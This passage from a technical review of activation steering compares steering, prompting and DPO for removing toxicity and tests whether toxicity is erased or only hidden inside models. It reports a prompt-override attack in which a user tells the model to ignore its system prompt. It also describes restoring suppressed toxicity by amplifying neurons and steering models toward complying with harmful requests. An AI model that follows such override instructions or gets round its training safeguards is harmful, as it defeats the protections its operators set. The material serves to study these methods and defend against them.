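| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 60% | 28% |

DPO left less toxicity and raised perplexity less on every model. However, it trained on 24,576 pairs, 54 times as many examples as LoRA had in the other comparison, so its advantage may come from the quantity of data as well as from the bad examples.

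Yang and colleagues then tried to copy the effect of DPO without changing any weights. They found that DPO made small changes to neurons throughout the feed-forward layers, so they edited neuron activations according to whether each neuron's output pointed toward or away from the toxicity direction. At the mildest setting, this reduced toxicity as much as DPO on Llama and more than DPO on the other three models, with perplexity close to normal. However, the models' predictions overlapped less with the real wording of Wikipedia sentences. On Llama, the overlap score fell from 0.225 to 0.196. An activation edit can therefore compete with strong fine-tuning on toxicity, but this one changed many neurons rather than a single direction.

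The main advantage of simple steering over strong fine-tuning is that it takes less time to train. *LinEAS* reports that, with 32 training examples, ITI took 4 seconds to fit and Linear AcT took 16 seconds, compared with 99 minutes for a baseline trained by reinforcement learning.

### Turning an added concept into a removed one

Steering vectors can also be trained on pairs of texts. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained vectors with RePS (reference-free preference steering). Each training example has a request, an ordinary reply and a reply that includes the concept. When the concept is online gambling, one such reply compares the noble houses of *Game of Thrones* to slot machines and roulette tables.

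Training minimises

loss = −log σ(Δ₊) − log σ(Δ₋)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). To compute Δ₊, the program adds the vector v to the activations at a randomly chosen strength. It then takes the average log-probability per token of the concept reply, multiplies it by a weight, and subtracts the average for the ordinary reply. The weight is at least 1 and is larger when the unsteered model finds the concept reply improbable. To compute Δ₋, it swaps the two replies and projects the vector out instead of adding it:

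h' = h − max(0, h·v)v / (v·v)

The vector is thus trained to make the concept more likely when added and less likely when removed. Unlike ordinary projection, this removal step leaves activations unchanged if they already point away from the concept. But the researchers tested suppression with plain subtraction, applying the same vector at a negative strength. For each concept, they used five requests to choose the strength and another five to test it.

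An LLM judge gave each reply scores from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the request and for fluency. To score suppression, Wu and colleagues replaced the concept score s with 2 − s and took the harmonic mean of the three numbers:

suppression score = 3 / (1/(2 − s) + 1/instruction score + 1/fluency score)

The harmonic mean penalises a low score on any one measure. A reply that omits the concept and fully follows the request, but scores only 0.5 for fluency, gets 1.0 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.5. The model that prints only commas would get zero. This makes the test more relevant to fluent removal than a toxicity score alone, but a low combined score doesn't show whether the concept persisted or the writing got worse.

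For comparison, GPT-4o mini wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction that the tested model reads before the user's request, telling it to avoid the concept. On four sets of topics for the smaller Gemma 2 models, prompting scored 1.40 to 1.45 and the RePS vectors scored 0.83 to 1.21. Vectors trained only to predict concept replies did about as well as RePS on these models. On the larger Gemma 3 models, RePS scored 10% to 13% higher than those vectors but still lower than prompting.

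Wu and colleagues also tried to suppress 20 rules of format, such as using emojis or replying in Spanish, with and without a user who told the model to ignore its system prompt. The Gemma 3 results were:

| What the model had to avoid | Prompt, 12B | RePS vector, 12B | Prompt, 27B | RePS vector, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 1.297 | 1.035 | 1.258 | 1.031 |
| Formats | 0.769 | 1.104 | 0.774 | 0.960 |
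| Formats, with the user attacking the prompt | 0.427 | 0.870 | 0.275 | 0.734 |

Prompting was better for topics, and steering was better for formats even without an attack. Putting the system prompt after the request raised prompting's score without an attack to 0.815 on both models, which narrowed the gap, but it made prompting even weaker under attack. A model that follows instructions well is also good at following an instruction to ignore earlier ones. On the 27B model, the attack lowered prompting's score by 64% and the steering vector's by 24%.

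### Do the two studies agree?

Macocco and colleagues found that steering beat prompting at removing toxicity, while Wu and colleagues found that it lost to prompting at removing topics. These findings seem to conflict, but the studies differ in many ways that could affect the results. Wu and colleagues used a prompt written for each concept, included fluency and relevance in the score, and tested only instruction-tuned models. Macocco and colleagues used ten stock prompts and scored only toxicity. Toxicity is also harder to isolate than a topic such as gambling, which a model can avoid by leaving out a few nouns, because text on any subject can be insulting.

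The studies' results agree when the prompts are hostile. Steering held up better than prompting against TET prompts, which are designed to elicit abuse, and against attacks on Gemma designed to elicit a forbidden format. The user's requests in the topic test also invited the concept, but they did not tell the model to ignore its instructions. The most plausible reading is that a good prompt suppresses a concept at least as well as a vector when the rest of the input does not counteract it, but that a vector is harder to override. The format results without an attack don't fit this reading neatly, and neither study tested toxicity with a score that included fluency.

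### Instruction-tuned models

Macocco and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use as chatbots, were much harder to steer. When they tried to add a concept, the steered text was mostly indistinguishable from unsteered text. It was fluent and followed the request but lacked the concept. Steering worked better for removal, usually reducing toxicity at least mildly. Both addition and removal became less effective as the models got larger.

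Toxicity may be easier to remove because instruction tuning usually includes training against abuse, so the vector pushes the model in a direction it was already trained to go. Steering toward toxicity works against that training. Braun and colleagues found that Llama 8B stayed mostly non-toxic under such steering until its text began to break down.

Instruction-tuned models can be steered, but the type of vector matters a lot. All the Gemma models that Wu and colleagues tested were instruction-tuned. Difference-in-means vectors scored only 0.16 to 0.32 out of 2 at adding topics to Gemma 2's replies, while RePS vectors scored 0.61 to 0.89. On one set of topics, RePS beat prompting, by 0.756 to 0.698. *HyperSteer* (2025), which trains a second network to produce a vector from a written description of the concept, matches prompting at adding concepts. The resistance that Macocco and colleagues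 found may therefore apply mainly to vectors and maps computed from activation statistics, or to the steering strengths they used.

Base models are not always easier to steer than models with further training. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) tested successive training stages of the open model OLMo-3 7B and found that the base version did not respond to steering, possibly because the test required it to follow instructions. Versions trained for reasoning responded more than those trained for ordinary chat.

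A chatbot can also recover from steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic. In 3.8% of cases, its output included a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and then returned to the subject while the steering was still on. They warn that the same tendency could interfere with beneficial steering. Such explicit self-correction is too rare to explain the near-total failure to add concepts in the other study.

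Prompting and steering can also be combined in a chatbot. Braun and colleagues found that prompting barely affected the quality of summaries. Its effect was weaker than steering's on small models and about equal on large ones. In one removal test on Llama 3.2 1B, a prompt discouraging a topic lowered the topic's score only from 0.14 to 0.13. A steering vector lowered it to 0.10 at a strength of −1 and to 0.02 at −2, but quality fell substantially in all the models at strengths above 2 or below −2.

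Adding a prompt let the researchers use a weaker vector. Shifting the sentiment of Gemma 12B's summaries by about 0.5 in either direction took a strength of about 1.5 with steering alone but only 0.5 with a matching prompt. The lower strength may not have mattered much for sentiment, since steering at 1.5 left the quality of Llama 8B's summaries stable, but it could help with vectors that reduce quality at lower strengths. The summaries contained too little toxicity, as they had with steering alone, to show whether adding a prompt would also help detoxification.

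## Is the concept gone from the model or only absent from the text?

A prompt that forbids a concept can keep it out of the text while making it easier to detect inside the model. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares instructions to avoid a concept with similar prompts that don't mention it. Linear probes detected the concept more easily under the instructions, mainly in roughly the first four layers, and the difference faded in deeper layers. Some of this is unsurprising because the instruction itself names the concept, but the result still clearly shows that a concept can be absent from the text and readable in the activations.

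If a steered model stops writing insults, toxicity may be missing from its activations (erasure), or it may still be there without appearing in the text (coexistence). The vector may also have disrupted the model so badly that it lost toxicity along with everything else. Checking the text for fluency can reveal this general damage, but telling erasure from coexistence requires looking inside the model.

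### Old probes and new ones

If a toxicity probe trained before the edit fails on the steered activations, that is little evidence that the concept is gone, because the edit may only have moved the activations across the probe's threshold. A new probe trained on the steered activations can detect the concept after such a shift.

Simai and colleagues ran both tests on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one toxicity probe on unsteered activations and froze it, then trained new probes after each edit. The last column gives the accuracy of new probes after the researchers reversed the edit, which someone who knew its formula could do.

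| Edit | Toxic states the old probe calls harmless | Accuracy of new probes | Accuracy after reversing the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 86.8% | – |
| Mean matching | 79.5% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Activation addition | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Mean-and-covariance matching | 93.7% | 71.3% | 84.9% |
| Nonlinear method, replacing the whole activation | 92.9% | 77.1% | 77.1% (no inverse exists) |

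After activation addition, the old probe classified nearly every toxic state as harmless, but new probes could still tell the toxic states from the harmless ones every time.

The 100% is odd because new probes reach only 86.8% without steering, and shifting every state by the same amount would not change that figure. This test probably shifted toxic and harmless states differently, so the probes could identify the label from the shift itself. A gate could have the same effect, because it moves only the states that look toxic. Gated steering might therefore make toxicity easier to detect in the activations while removing it from the text.

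Mean-and-covariance matching hid toxicity from the probes much better, but it did not remove the information. After the edit, the probes scored 71.3%, about what a probe could achieve from the prompt's topic alone (71.4%). When the edit was reversed, they scored 84.9%. An invertible map destroys no information, so a perfect probe would have scored the same before and after the reversal. The probes here were neural networks with five hidden layers, and they still missed information about toxicity that was in the activations. A probe's failure is therefore direct evidence only about that kind of probe, trained on that much data, and indirect evidence about the activations.

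The nonlinear method has no inverse, and it removed a good deal of the concept. However, this version ruined the text during generation. Simai and colleagues used a gentler version for detoxification.

Like the old probe's failure, a plot in Wang and colleagues' study of attention heads suggests that steering moves toxic activations. The plot reduces one head's activations to two dimensions, and the toxic ones shift together into a new region under steering. The researchers take this as confirmation that steering transforms the activations to suppress toxicity. But if the toxic activations have a region to themselves, a new probe should find them easily.

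### The layers after the edit

A concept that probes cannot read at the edited layer can become readable again at later layers. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used iterative nullspace projection to remove part-of-speech information from BERT's activations, then trained new probes at every later layer. These probes scored only 6 to 13 percentage points below normal when the edit was made at any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points below when it was made at layers in the second half of the network.

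The projection removes only what linear probes can find, so later layers can reconstruct the concept from information encoded nonlinearly. They can also recover it from unedited tokens, which is why Simai and colleagues steered only after the last layer.

Each layer needs its own probe. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, trained toxicity probes at many layers of Llama 3.1 8B and compared their directions. Most pairs from different layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, though directions from the late layers were more similar. A probe trained at layer 10 could therefore fail at layer 20 even in an unsteered model. A vector that removes the toxicity direction at one layer may also leave most of the direction that a later layer uses.

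### Reading activations as words

Another test, the logit lens, takes the output matrix that the model normally uses to score words after the last layer and applies it to the activation at every layer. This gives a rough picture of which words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. If swearwords become likely in the middle layers and unlikely by the end, the concept is present in the activations and something later in the model suppresses it.

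*IF-GUIDE* (2025) used this test on 426 prompts for which a base model's next word was toxic. In both the base model and a version trained with DPO, the probability of toxic words began to rise around layer 10 and then increased sharply. A third version, trained with estimates of how much each piece of training data contributed to toxicity, did not show this rise. Two models that both produce less toxic text can therefore differ greatly in their intermediate layers.

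A flat line on the logit lens is weaker evidence that a concept is absent than a rise is that it is present. The lens decodes every layer as if it were the last, but toxicity has a different direction in early layers, so it may be present there without raising the score of any swearword. The test also tracks only particular words, so it would miss contempt expressed in polite language.

With steering, part of the drop is automatic, because subtracting a vector immediately lowers the lens scores of the words it favours. This would happen even if later layers restored the toxicity, so the informative readings come from layers well after the edit. If the edit comes after the last layer, there are no later layers to read. The activations before the edit are the same as they would be for the same text without steering, so any toxicity in them is still there.

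### Checking the autoencoder's features

A sparse autoencoder can show which toxic features remain active after steering. It gives more detail than a single probe and might show, for instance, that a feature for profanity is inactive while one for threats is still active. But subtracting enough of a feature's own direction will usually push its reading to zero, so a zero reading for the steered feature is expected. It is more useful to check whether related features stay active, especially in later layers.

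An autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may also represent steered ones poorly. If it can't reconstruct a steered activation accurately, its features miss some of the information there. The concept's feature may then be inactive even though the concept is still present in the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) audited image generators from which other methods had supposedly erased a concept, such as bicycles. It injected directions from autoencoder features into the model to see whether the concept came back. For one erasure method, one way of choosing features recovered nothing, but another recovered five concepts, including bicycles, trucks and nudity. An audit that recovers nothing therefore rules out only the directions, places and strengths it tried.

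A successful audit may have put some of the concept back into the model rather than found it there. The injected directions carry information from the original model, and they could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't ask for it.

Asking the model about the concept is a cruder test, but it avoids this problem. Goyal and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B about toxic concepts while steering against toxic features at strengths of 1 and 2. The model still answered coherently, except where the steering disrupted particular toxic words. The knowledge clearly survived, although the steering acted only on tokens that triggered the feature.

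### Does the model use what a probe can read?

The internal tests described so far all measure whether information is present, not whether the model uses it. A probe can read the topic of a text from activations that have no further role in choosing the next word. To find out whether the model uses a concept, researchers have to remove it and see what changes.

A common version of this test projects out the direction that a probe found and measures the loss in performance. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why the result is hard to interpret. Suppose a model stores the same label y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Projecting that number out leaves (0, y). Performance collapses if the later layers read the first number, but doesn't change if they read the second. In both cases, a new probe can still read y perfectly from the second number, so neither result shows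 what the model would do without y.

Jiang found both patterns in small sequence models. In a task that requires tracking how deeply brackets are nested, projecting out one direction lowered a transformer's accuracy by close to a third, yet the depth could still be recovered with a new probe as well as before. On another task, which asks whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones, the same edit lowered a pretrained model's accuracy by only 0.02%. The model lost almost all of its accuracy when Jiang removed many directions by iterative nullspace projection, so the small loss from removing one direction didn't prove that the model wasn't using the information.

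Removing many directions can itself do damage, so Jiang also removed random sets of the same size for comparison. Across two pretrained models, removing the information lowered accuracy by a relative 71% and 89%, while removing the random sets lowered it by less than 3%. None of these tasks involved toxicity or open-ended text, but the warning applies to any steering experiment that projects out one direction and reports that the text stayed fluent.

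### Amnesic probing

The design that Jiang built on comes from Elazar and colleagues, who wanted to know whether BERT depends on grammatical information when it predicts a word. Amnesic probing works as follows:

1. Train a probe to check that the property is readable.
2. Remove the property by iterative nullspace projection.
3. Pass the edited activations to the rest of the model and measure how often it predicts the right word.
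4. Repeat with the same number of random directions removed.
5. Give the model the correct label for the removed property, retrain the part that predicts words, and see whether accuracy recovers.

The random-direction control measures how much of the performance loss comes from having fewer dimensions. The restoration control tests whether the projection also removed other information. If restoring the label alone brings performance back, losing the label is enough to explain the drop.

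Before any edit, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time. In this version of the test, the input included the word to be predicted, so the task was easy.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before (always guessing the commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | After restoring the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
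| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |

Part of speech is the clearest case. Removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 points for random removal, and restoring the label reversed the loss. The restored scores are above 94% because the extra training and the label also raise an unedited model's accuracy by 3 to 4 points. After the removal, BERT tended to replace small grammatical words with nouns and verbs, in one case replacing "and" with "rotate".

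Probes could also detect where phrases end, but removing that information didn't hurt word prediction. BERT may use it in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, but not at the point where they removed it. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal.

For grammatical role, the drop in accuracy to 7.1% is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy nearly as much. Restoring the label didn't bring accuracy back to normal either, so the projection must have removed a lot of other information too.

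This design could be applied to toxicity to test whether ordinary word prediction depends on the component that the vector removes. Ideally, removing it would make insults less likely and worsen predictions on harmless text no more than removing random directions would. If predictions on harmless text did get worse, restoring a toxic-or-harmless label would show whether the model had relied on information about toxicity or on something else that was removed with it, such as informality. A null result would not rule out that the model uses information about toxicity in a nonlinear form.

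### Backups and counterweights

Removing one part of a model can also have little effect because other parts make up for it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds components that seem unimportant in the intact model but become important once the main ones are gone. So if switching off a "toxic" attention head changes nothing, a backup may be doing the same job, and only removing both would reveal the effect.

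This compensation can occur without any reaction to the damage if some components always subtract from a signal in proportion to its size, as Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Suppose one part of a model adds 10 units of toxicity and another normally subtracts 3, leaving 7. Removing the first part leaves the second with nothing to subtract from, so toxicity falls by 7 rather than 10, which looks like a repair of 3 units. In tests on factual questions with four models, 68 of 81 directions in later layers responded linearly in this way.

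Someone testing a toxicity vector should remove the component by several different amounts. If the effect changes in proportion to the amount removed, that would suggest another part of the model was counteracting the component all along. A sudden change might mean that another part has started doing the component's job.

### Steering as a maintained push

A steering vector may put the model into a new state early on, from which the later layers continue computing. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one.

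If the unsteered residual stream activation at some later layer is h, the steered activation is h + v + c, where v is the steering vector and c is the total change in what the layers in between write. Subtracting v leaves h + c. If those layers have already responded to v by writing their own representation of its effect, c should be enough to sustain that effect.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four word tasks, including turning verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. They built each vector from the average outputs of a few attention heads on prompts that demonstrate the task. Seven vectors in each model had a clear effect. Subtracting any of these fourteen vectors eliminated its task-specific effect, except late in the network. Much of the effect survived only when they subtracted the vector at layers 22 to 24 of Qwen's 28, or layers 18 to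 25 of Llama's 32.

For most of the network, the effect therefore depended on the vector itself remaining present, because what the layers had already computed from it was not enough. The effect did survive late in the network, but this is hard to interpret because unrelated vectors of matched size had also begun to affect the answers by then.

A second experiment, with one task in each model, supports this reading. In Qwen, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations when it could and couldn't do the task. In Llama, it was 26 times as long. Shrinking the vectors to that typical length left them with almost no effect. Transplanting the model's own activation at that one layer from a prompt that demonstrated the task also did almost nothing. The steering had produced the right answer without recreating the state in which the model normally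 produces it.

If toxicity vectors behave in the same way, the model's toxic signal persists through most of the network and the vector only outweighs it. Cancelling the vector halfway through the network should then bring the insults back. But Shih and colleagues tested short answers to word tasks, with vectors added once at the end of the prompt. A detoxification vector usually acts at every token, and its effect can also carry forward through the polite words the model has already generated. The layer numbers, and even the overall result, may therefore not carry over.

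### What preference training did to toxicity

The best-known case study of hidden toxicity, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), examines GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO rather than steering.

They concentrated on the feed-forward layers, which consist of thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron has a key vector k, which determines when it responds, and a value vector, which it adds to the residual stream:

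neuron's output = σ(k·x) × value vector

Here x is the incoming activation and σ is a function that stays near zero for negative inputs. The researchers looked for value vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as a toxicity probe, and found that many made swearwords and insults more likely. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer cut toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's own direction cut it to 0.245.

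DPO reduced toxicity to 0.208 but barely changed those vectors. Every set of weights in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in x that made the toxic neurons' keys respond less strongly. Lee and colleagues concluded that training had bypassed the toxic vectors without removing them. The output probabilities also support this. For the prompt "You are such a piece of", the trained model's most likely next word was "work", but a swearword still ranked third.

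They then tested whether the toxicity could be restored. They multiplied by ten the keys of the seven neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe, so that the same activation triggered those neurons more strongly. Perplexity on Wikipedia text hardly changed, but toxicity rose back to 0.458, about where it had started, so the model clearly still had the ability to write abuse.

That result doesn't prove that DPO works by suppressing those neurons, because amplifying seven neurons that strongly promote insults might make almost any model abusive, however it had become polite. Yang and colleagues later tested the explanation more directly in four models. They used a technique called activation patching, in which they took the model before DPO and set chosen neurons to their average activation after DPO. If DPO works by suppressing the toxic neurons, patching only those neurons should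 reproduce most of the fall in toxicity.

| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | Copying the 256 most toxic neurons | Copying all neurons that came to push less toward toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 Medium, 16% in Mistral and only about 3% in the other two models. The rest came from small changes across the whole network. Slightly more than half of all neurons shifted away from toxicity, and the others shifted toward it. Those that shifted away included neurons that promote toxic content and became less active, as well as neurons that promote the opposite and became more active.

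Yang and colleagues copied activations only for the half of the neurons that had moved away from toxicity. This left less toxicity than DPO in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral, and slightly more in Gemma and Llama. The cases where it beat DPO are less impressive because DPO's own result includes the neurons that moved toward toxicity. The copied activations were also averages over all prompts, so they didn't vary with context as real ones would. The models' predictions overlapped slightly less with real Wikipedia text.

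Yang and colleagues' newer account proposes a different mechanism but still holds that toxicity survives training. They describe the harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked", which is consistent with the rise of toxic words in the middle layers of the DPO model in *IF-GUIDE*. For steering, their finding suggests that searching for a handful of toxic neurons will miss most of the difference between a polite model and an abusive one.

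New probes have also detected toxicity after preference training. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained the base model Gemma-3-1B with DPO, using either a text classifier or toxicity probes to choose the preferred replies. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to between 11% and 15%. After training with the text classifier, new linear probes ranked a toxic reply above a harmless one 77% of the time. This rate was 93% after training with one probe and 99% after training with ten.

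These numbers come from one training run and 100 test prompts, so only a dozen or so replies were toxic. The probes also used activations averaged over the model's own replies, which would be expected to reflect any insults those replies contained. The test shows that the trained model still represents toxicity when it writes toxic replies, but not whether it does so when its replies are polite.

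### A test plan for one toxicity vector

Suppose someone subtracts a toxicity vector at layer 15 of a 32-layer model and gets polite, readable text. These tests, in order, would show what has happened inside:

1. Generate continuations without steering, with the toxicity vector, and with several random vectors of the same length. Judge every text for toxicity and for fluency, prompt by prompt.
2. Run the steered and unsteered models on the same human-written texts, half of them toxic, with topics balanced between the halves. Fixed texts matter because the steered model's own writing contains fewer insults to detect.
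3. Train new linear and nonlinear probes at layer 15 and at every later layer. Train probes for topic and part of speech as well, to see what else has gone.
4. Take prompts on which the unsteered model is about to swear. Read the later layers as words, and list the toxic autoencoder features that are still active.
5. Remove whatever the new probes can still find, and compare the effect with removing the same number of random directions.
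6. Put the vector back at later and later layers, and note when the insults stop returning.

| Test | Erasure | Coexistence in the activations | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Clean and fluent | Clean and fluent | Often broken, and random vectors may reduce toxicity as much |
| New toxicity probes | No better than guessing at layer 15 and every later layer | Clearly better than guessing at one or more of these layers | May fail, but so do the probes for topic and part of speech |
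| Layers read as words | Swearwords stay unlikely | Swearwords become likely, then unlikely before the output | Unrelated or repeated words become likely |
| Autoencoder features | Toxic features silent, others normal, activation rebuilt accurately | Some toxic features still active | Many unrelated features change, or the activation can't be rebuilt |
| Removing what probes still find | Nothing left to remove | Changes predictions if the model uses it, and does no more than random directions if it doesn't | Hard to interpret, because predictions are already poor |
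| Putting the vector back later | Insults return only if the later layers can still use the restored signal | Insults return until late in the network, if the vector is a maintained push | Text may stay broken even after the vector is back |

If the topics can't be balanced, the baseline in the second row has to be a probe given only the topic, rather than random guessing.

No single row of the table is enough to show whether the concept is gone from the model. Putting the vector back is the least decisive test, because it restores both the missing signal and the means of using it. A fixed vector can't produce the result in the erasure column at layer 15, because it leaves toxic and harmless states as far apart as before, so the only open question is whether the later layers lose the distinction. Projection could pass the linear test at layer 15, but if a new probe finds toxicity again at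 layer 20, the result is coexistence, even if the text is polite.

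## What else changes when the text stays fluent?

A detoxified model could write fluent, polite text and still fail to explain to a teacher why a word is offensive. Fluency scores would not detect this, because an evasive or wrong answer can be as well written as a right one. Researchers therefore need separate tests for specificity, meaning that steering changes only the target concept.

### Three kinds of specificity

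In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic. Control specificity means it preserves behaviour closely related to the target. Robust specificity means it still preserves that related behaviour when conditions change.

For a toxicity vector, a test of general specificity could use essays and maths problems. A test of control specificity could check whether the model can still recognise an insult, quote one from a court transcript or explain why a slur offends people. Quoting is especially at risk because it requires the words that the vector makes less likely. Suppose the vector acts at the last layer and lowers an insulting word's score by 4. If the model is quoting a comment and the insult leads the next candidate by only 3, the model will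 misquote the comment, though the sentence may still be fluent. A test of robust specificity would repeat these tasks on text unlike the examples used to build the vector. With a vector built from recent web comments, the model might still be able to explain an insult in a tweet but not one in a 1930s novel.

Goyal and Daumé list 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. By their count, eight included a test of fluency or benchmark performance, two included a test of related behaviour, and none included a test of related behaviour under changed conditions. The count of eight is slightly too low because it leaves out RePS, whose scoring includes fluency.

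Their own experiment is about over-refusal, not toxicity. A chatbot trained to be safe may refuse to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The researchers steered models to answer such harmless requests, and the related behaviour to preserve was the refusal of requests that really are harmful. They compared five steering methods on four instruction-tuned models, built each vector from 256 examples, and chose the strength that best separated the two kinds of request on validation data. The results for difference-in-means were:

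| Model | Harmless requests answered | Perplexity of ordinary replies | MMLU | Maths problems | Safe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 3.84 → 3.88 | 55% → 48% | 45% → 50% | 97% → 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 3.78 → 4.40 | 62% → 59% | 19% → 18% | 88% → 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 3.92 → 3.84 | 49% → 50% | 31% → 32% | 95% → 87% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 7.27 → 7.70 | 29% → 29% | 0% → 0% | 92% → 96% |

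Four of the five methods caused no statistically significant change in perplexity, MMLU or maths on any model. The fifth, a vector trained directly on compliant replies, raised Qwen's perplexity from 3.78 to about 16 and cut its MMLU score from 62% to 33%. The other four methods may still have done damage. Llama 3.1 8B lost seven points on MMLU, a large drop if real, but 500 test questions may be too few to tell.

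Safety can decline even when the text stays fluent. With Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity and both benchmark scores improved slightly, but safe replies to harmful requests fell by eight points. Most other combinations of model and method lost little or no safety on this test. Safety generally held up less well when conditions changed.

The training examples for these vectors included correct refusals of harmful requests, and leaving those refusals out gave similar results. So adding examples of harmless quotation to the training data for a toxicity vector may not be enough to preserve the model's ability to quote.

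There is little direct evidence on whether detoxified models still recognise toxicity. Gemma could answer questions about toxic concepts while Goyal, Rathi and colleagues steered it against those concepts. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model from scratch on the least toxic 22% of its usual documents, then trained a toxicity classifier on its activations. The classifier's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the ordinary model. The loss is modest given how little toxic text the model had seen, and a steering vector does not change the weights.

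### Does coherent text mean correct answers?

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested feature steering, which changes the values of sparse autoencoder features. They used Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. From a written description of a behaviour, the tool generates contrasting examples, finds the features that distinguish them and chooses new values for those features. They gave two Llama models 171 MMLU questions and steered the models toward 14 styles, such as humorous or diplomatic. The models had to write out their reasoning, which an LLM judge rated for coherence from 1 to 5.

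| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: coherence, accuracy | Llama 3.3 70B: coherence, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No request for a style | 4.57, 64.1% | 4.95, 85.5% |
| Prompt | 4.63, 66.2% | 4.95, 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 2.24, 46.3% | 3.89, 73.4% |
| Both | 2.52, 52.9% | 4.41, 79.0% |

Steering with Auto Steer lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 18 points and the larger one's by 12. Asking for the style in the prompt didn't lower accuracy, but it changed the style less. Some of the drop may be due to formatting, since replies without a properly marked answer counted as wrong. The researchers tested only the tool's default strength, so a weaker setting might do less harm.

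Coherence fell along with accuracy here, so a reader would have noticed that something was wrong, but coherence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Across individual replies, its correlation with accuracy was 0.302 for the smaller model and 0.307 for the larger one. Sprejer and colleagues call this moderate but also conclude that falling coherence "directly predicts reasoning capability loss". That is too strong, because with a correlation of 0.3, a straight-line prediction from coherence accounts for about 9% of the variance in whether an answer is right.

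In a simplified case where half of all replies are coherent and half are correct, a correlation of 0.3 between coherence and correctness means that 65% of the coherent replies are correct, compared with 35% of the incoherent ones. Someone who trusts every coherent reply and rejects every incoherent one will judge 65% of replies correctly, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

Coherence is a better guide to average accuracy. Replies with a coherence score near 1 were right 30% to 35% of the time, and those with a score of 5 were right 70% to 90% of the time. But higher average coherence doesn't always mean higher accuracy. Steering the smaller model toward humour gave a coherence of 1.4 and an accuracy of 32.2%, while steering it toward an educational style gave a coherence of 1.7 and an accuracy of 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options.

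We can't tell from these figures whether steered replies that stayed coherent became less accurate. The 70% to 90% figure pools steered and unsteered replies, and most of the unsteered ones were highly coherent. To find out, one would have to compare only the fully coherent steered replies with unsteered replies to the same questions.

### Which other behaviours change?

Exam questions may also be the wrong place to look for side effects. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models toward less hallucination, less bias or more compliance with harmful requests, and measured what happened to everything else. They used 17 datasets covering, among other things, reasoning, moral judgment, political views and social behaviours such as flattering the user. Their measure of entanglement is the typical size of the change on datasets outside the target:

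entanglement = square root of the average of (steered score − unsteered score)²

If four other scores change by +1, −1, 0 and −10 points, the entanglement is about 5. Squaring the changes gives large ones more weight and means that unexpected improvements also count as side effects.

Social behaviours and moral or political judgment changed most, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. The highest average changes were above 10% for Llama 3.1 8B and around 5% for the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2% in every case. Researchers often check steering for damage with tests like MMLU, which may measure the abilities that steering is least likely to disturb. A vector that points from insults toward politeness could easily make a model more flattering, and these tests would not detect it.

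To compare methods, Siu and colleagues divided the improvement in the target behaviour by the entanglement. A higher ratio means more improvement for the same amount of side effect. Entanglement can't be negative, so a negative ratio means steering made the target behaviour worse.

| Method | Less hallucination: Gemma, Llama, Qwen | Less bias: Gemma, Llama, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
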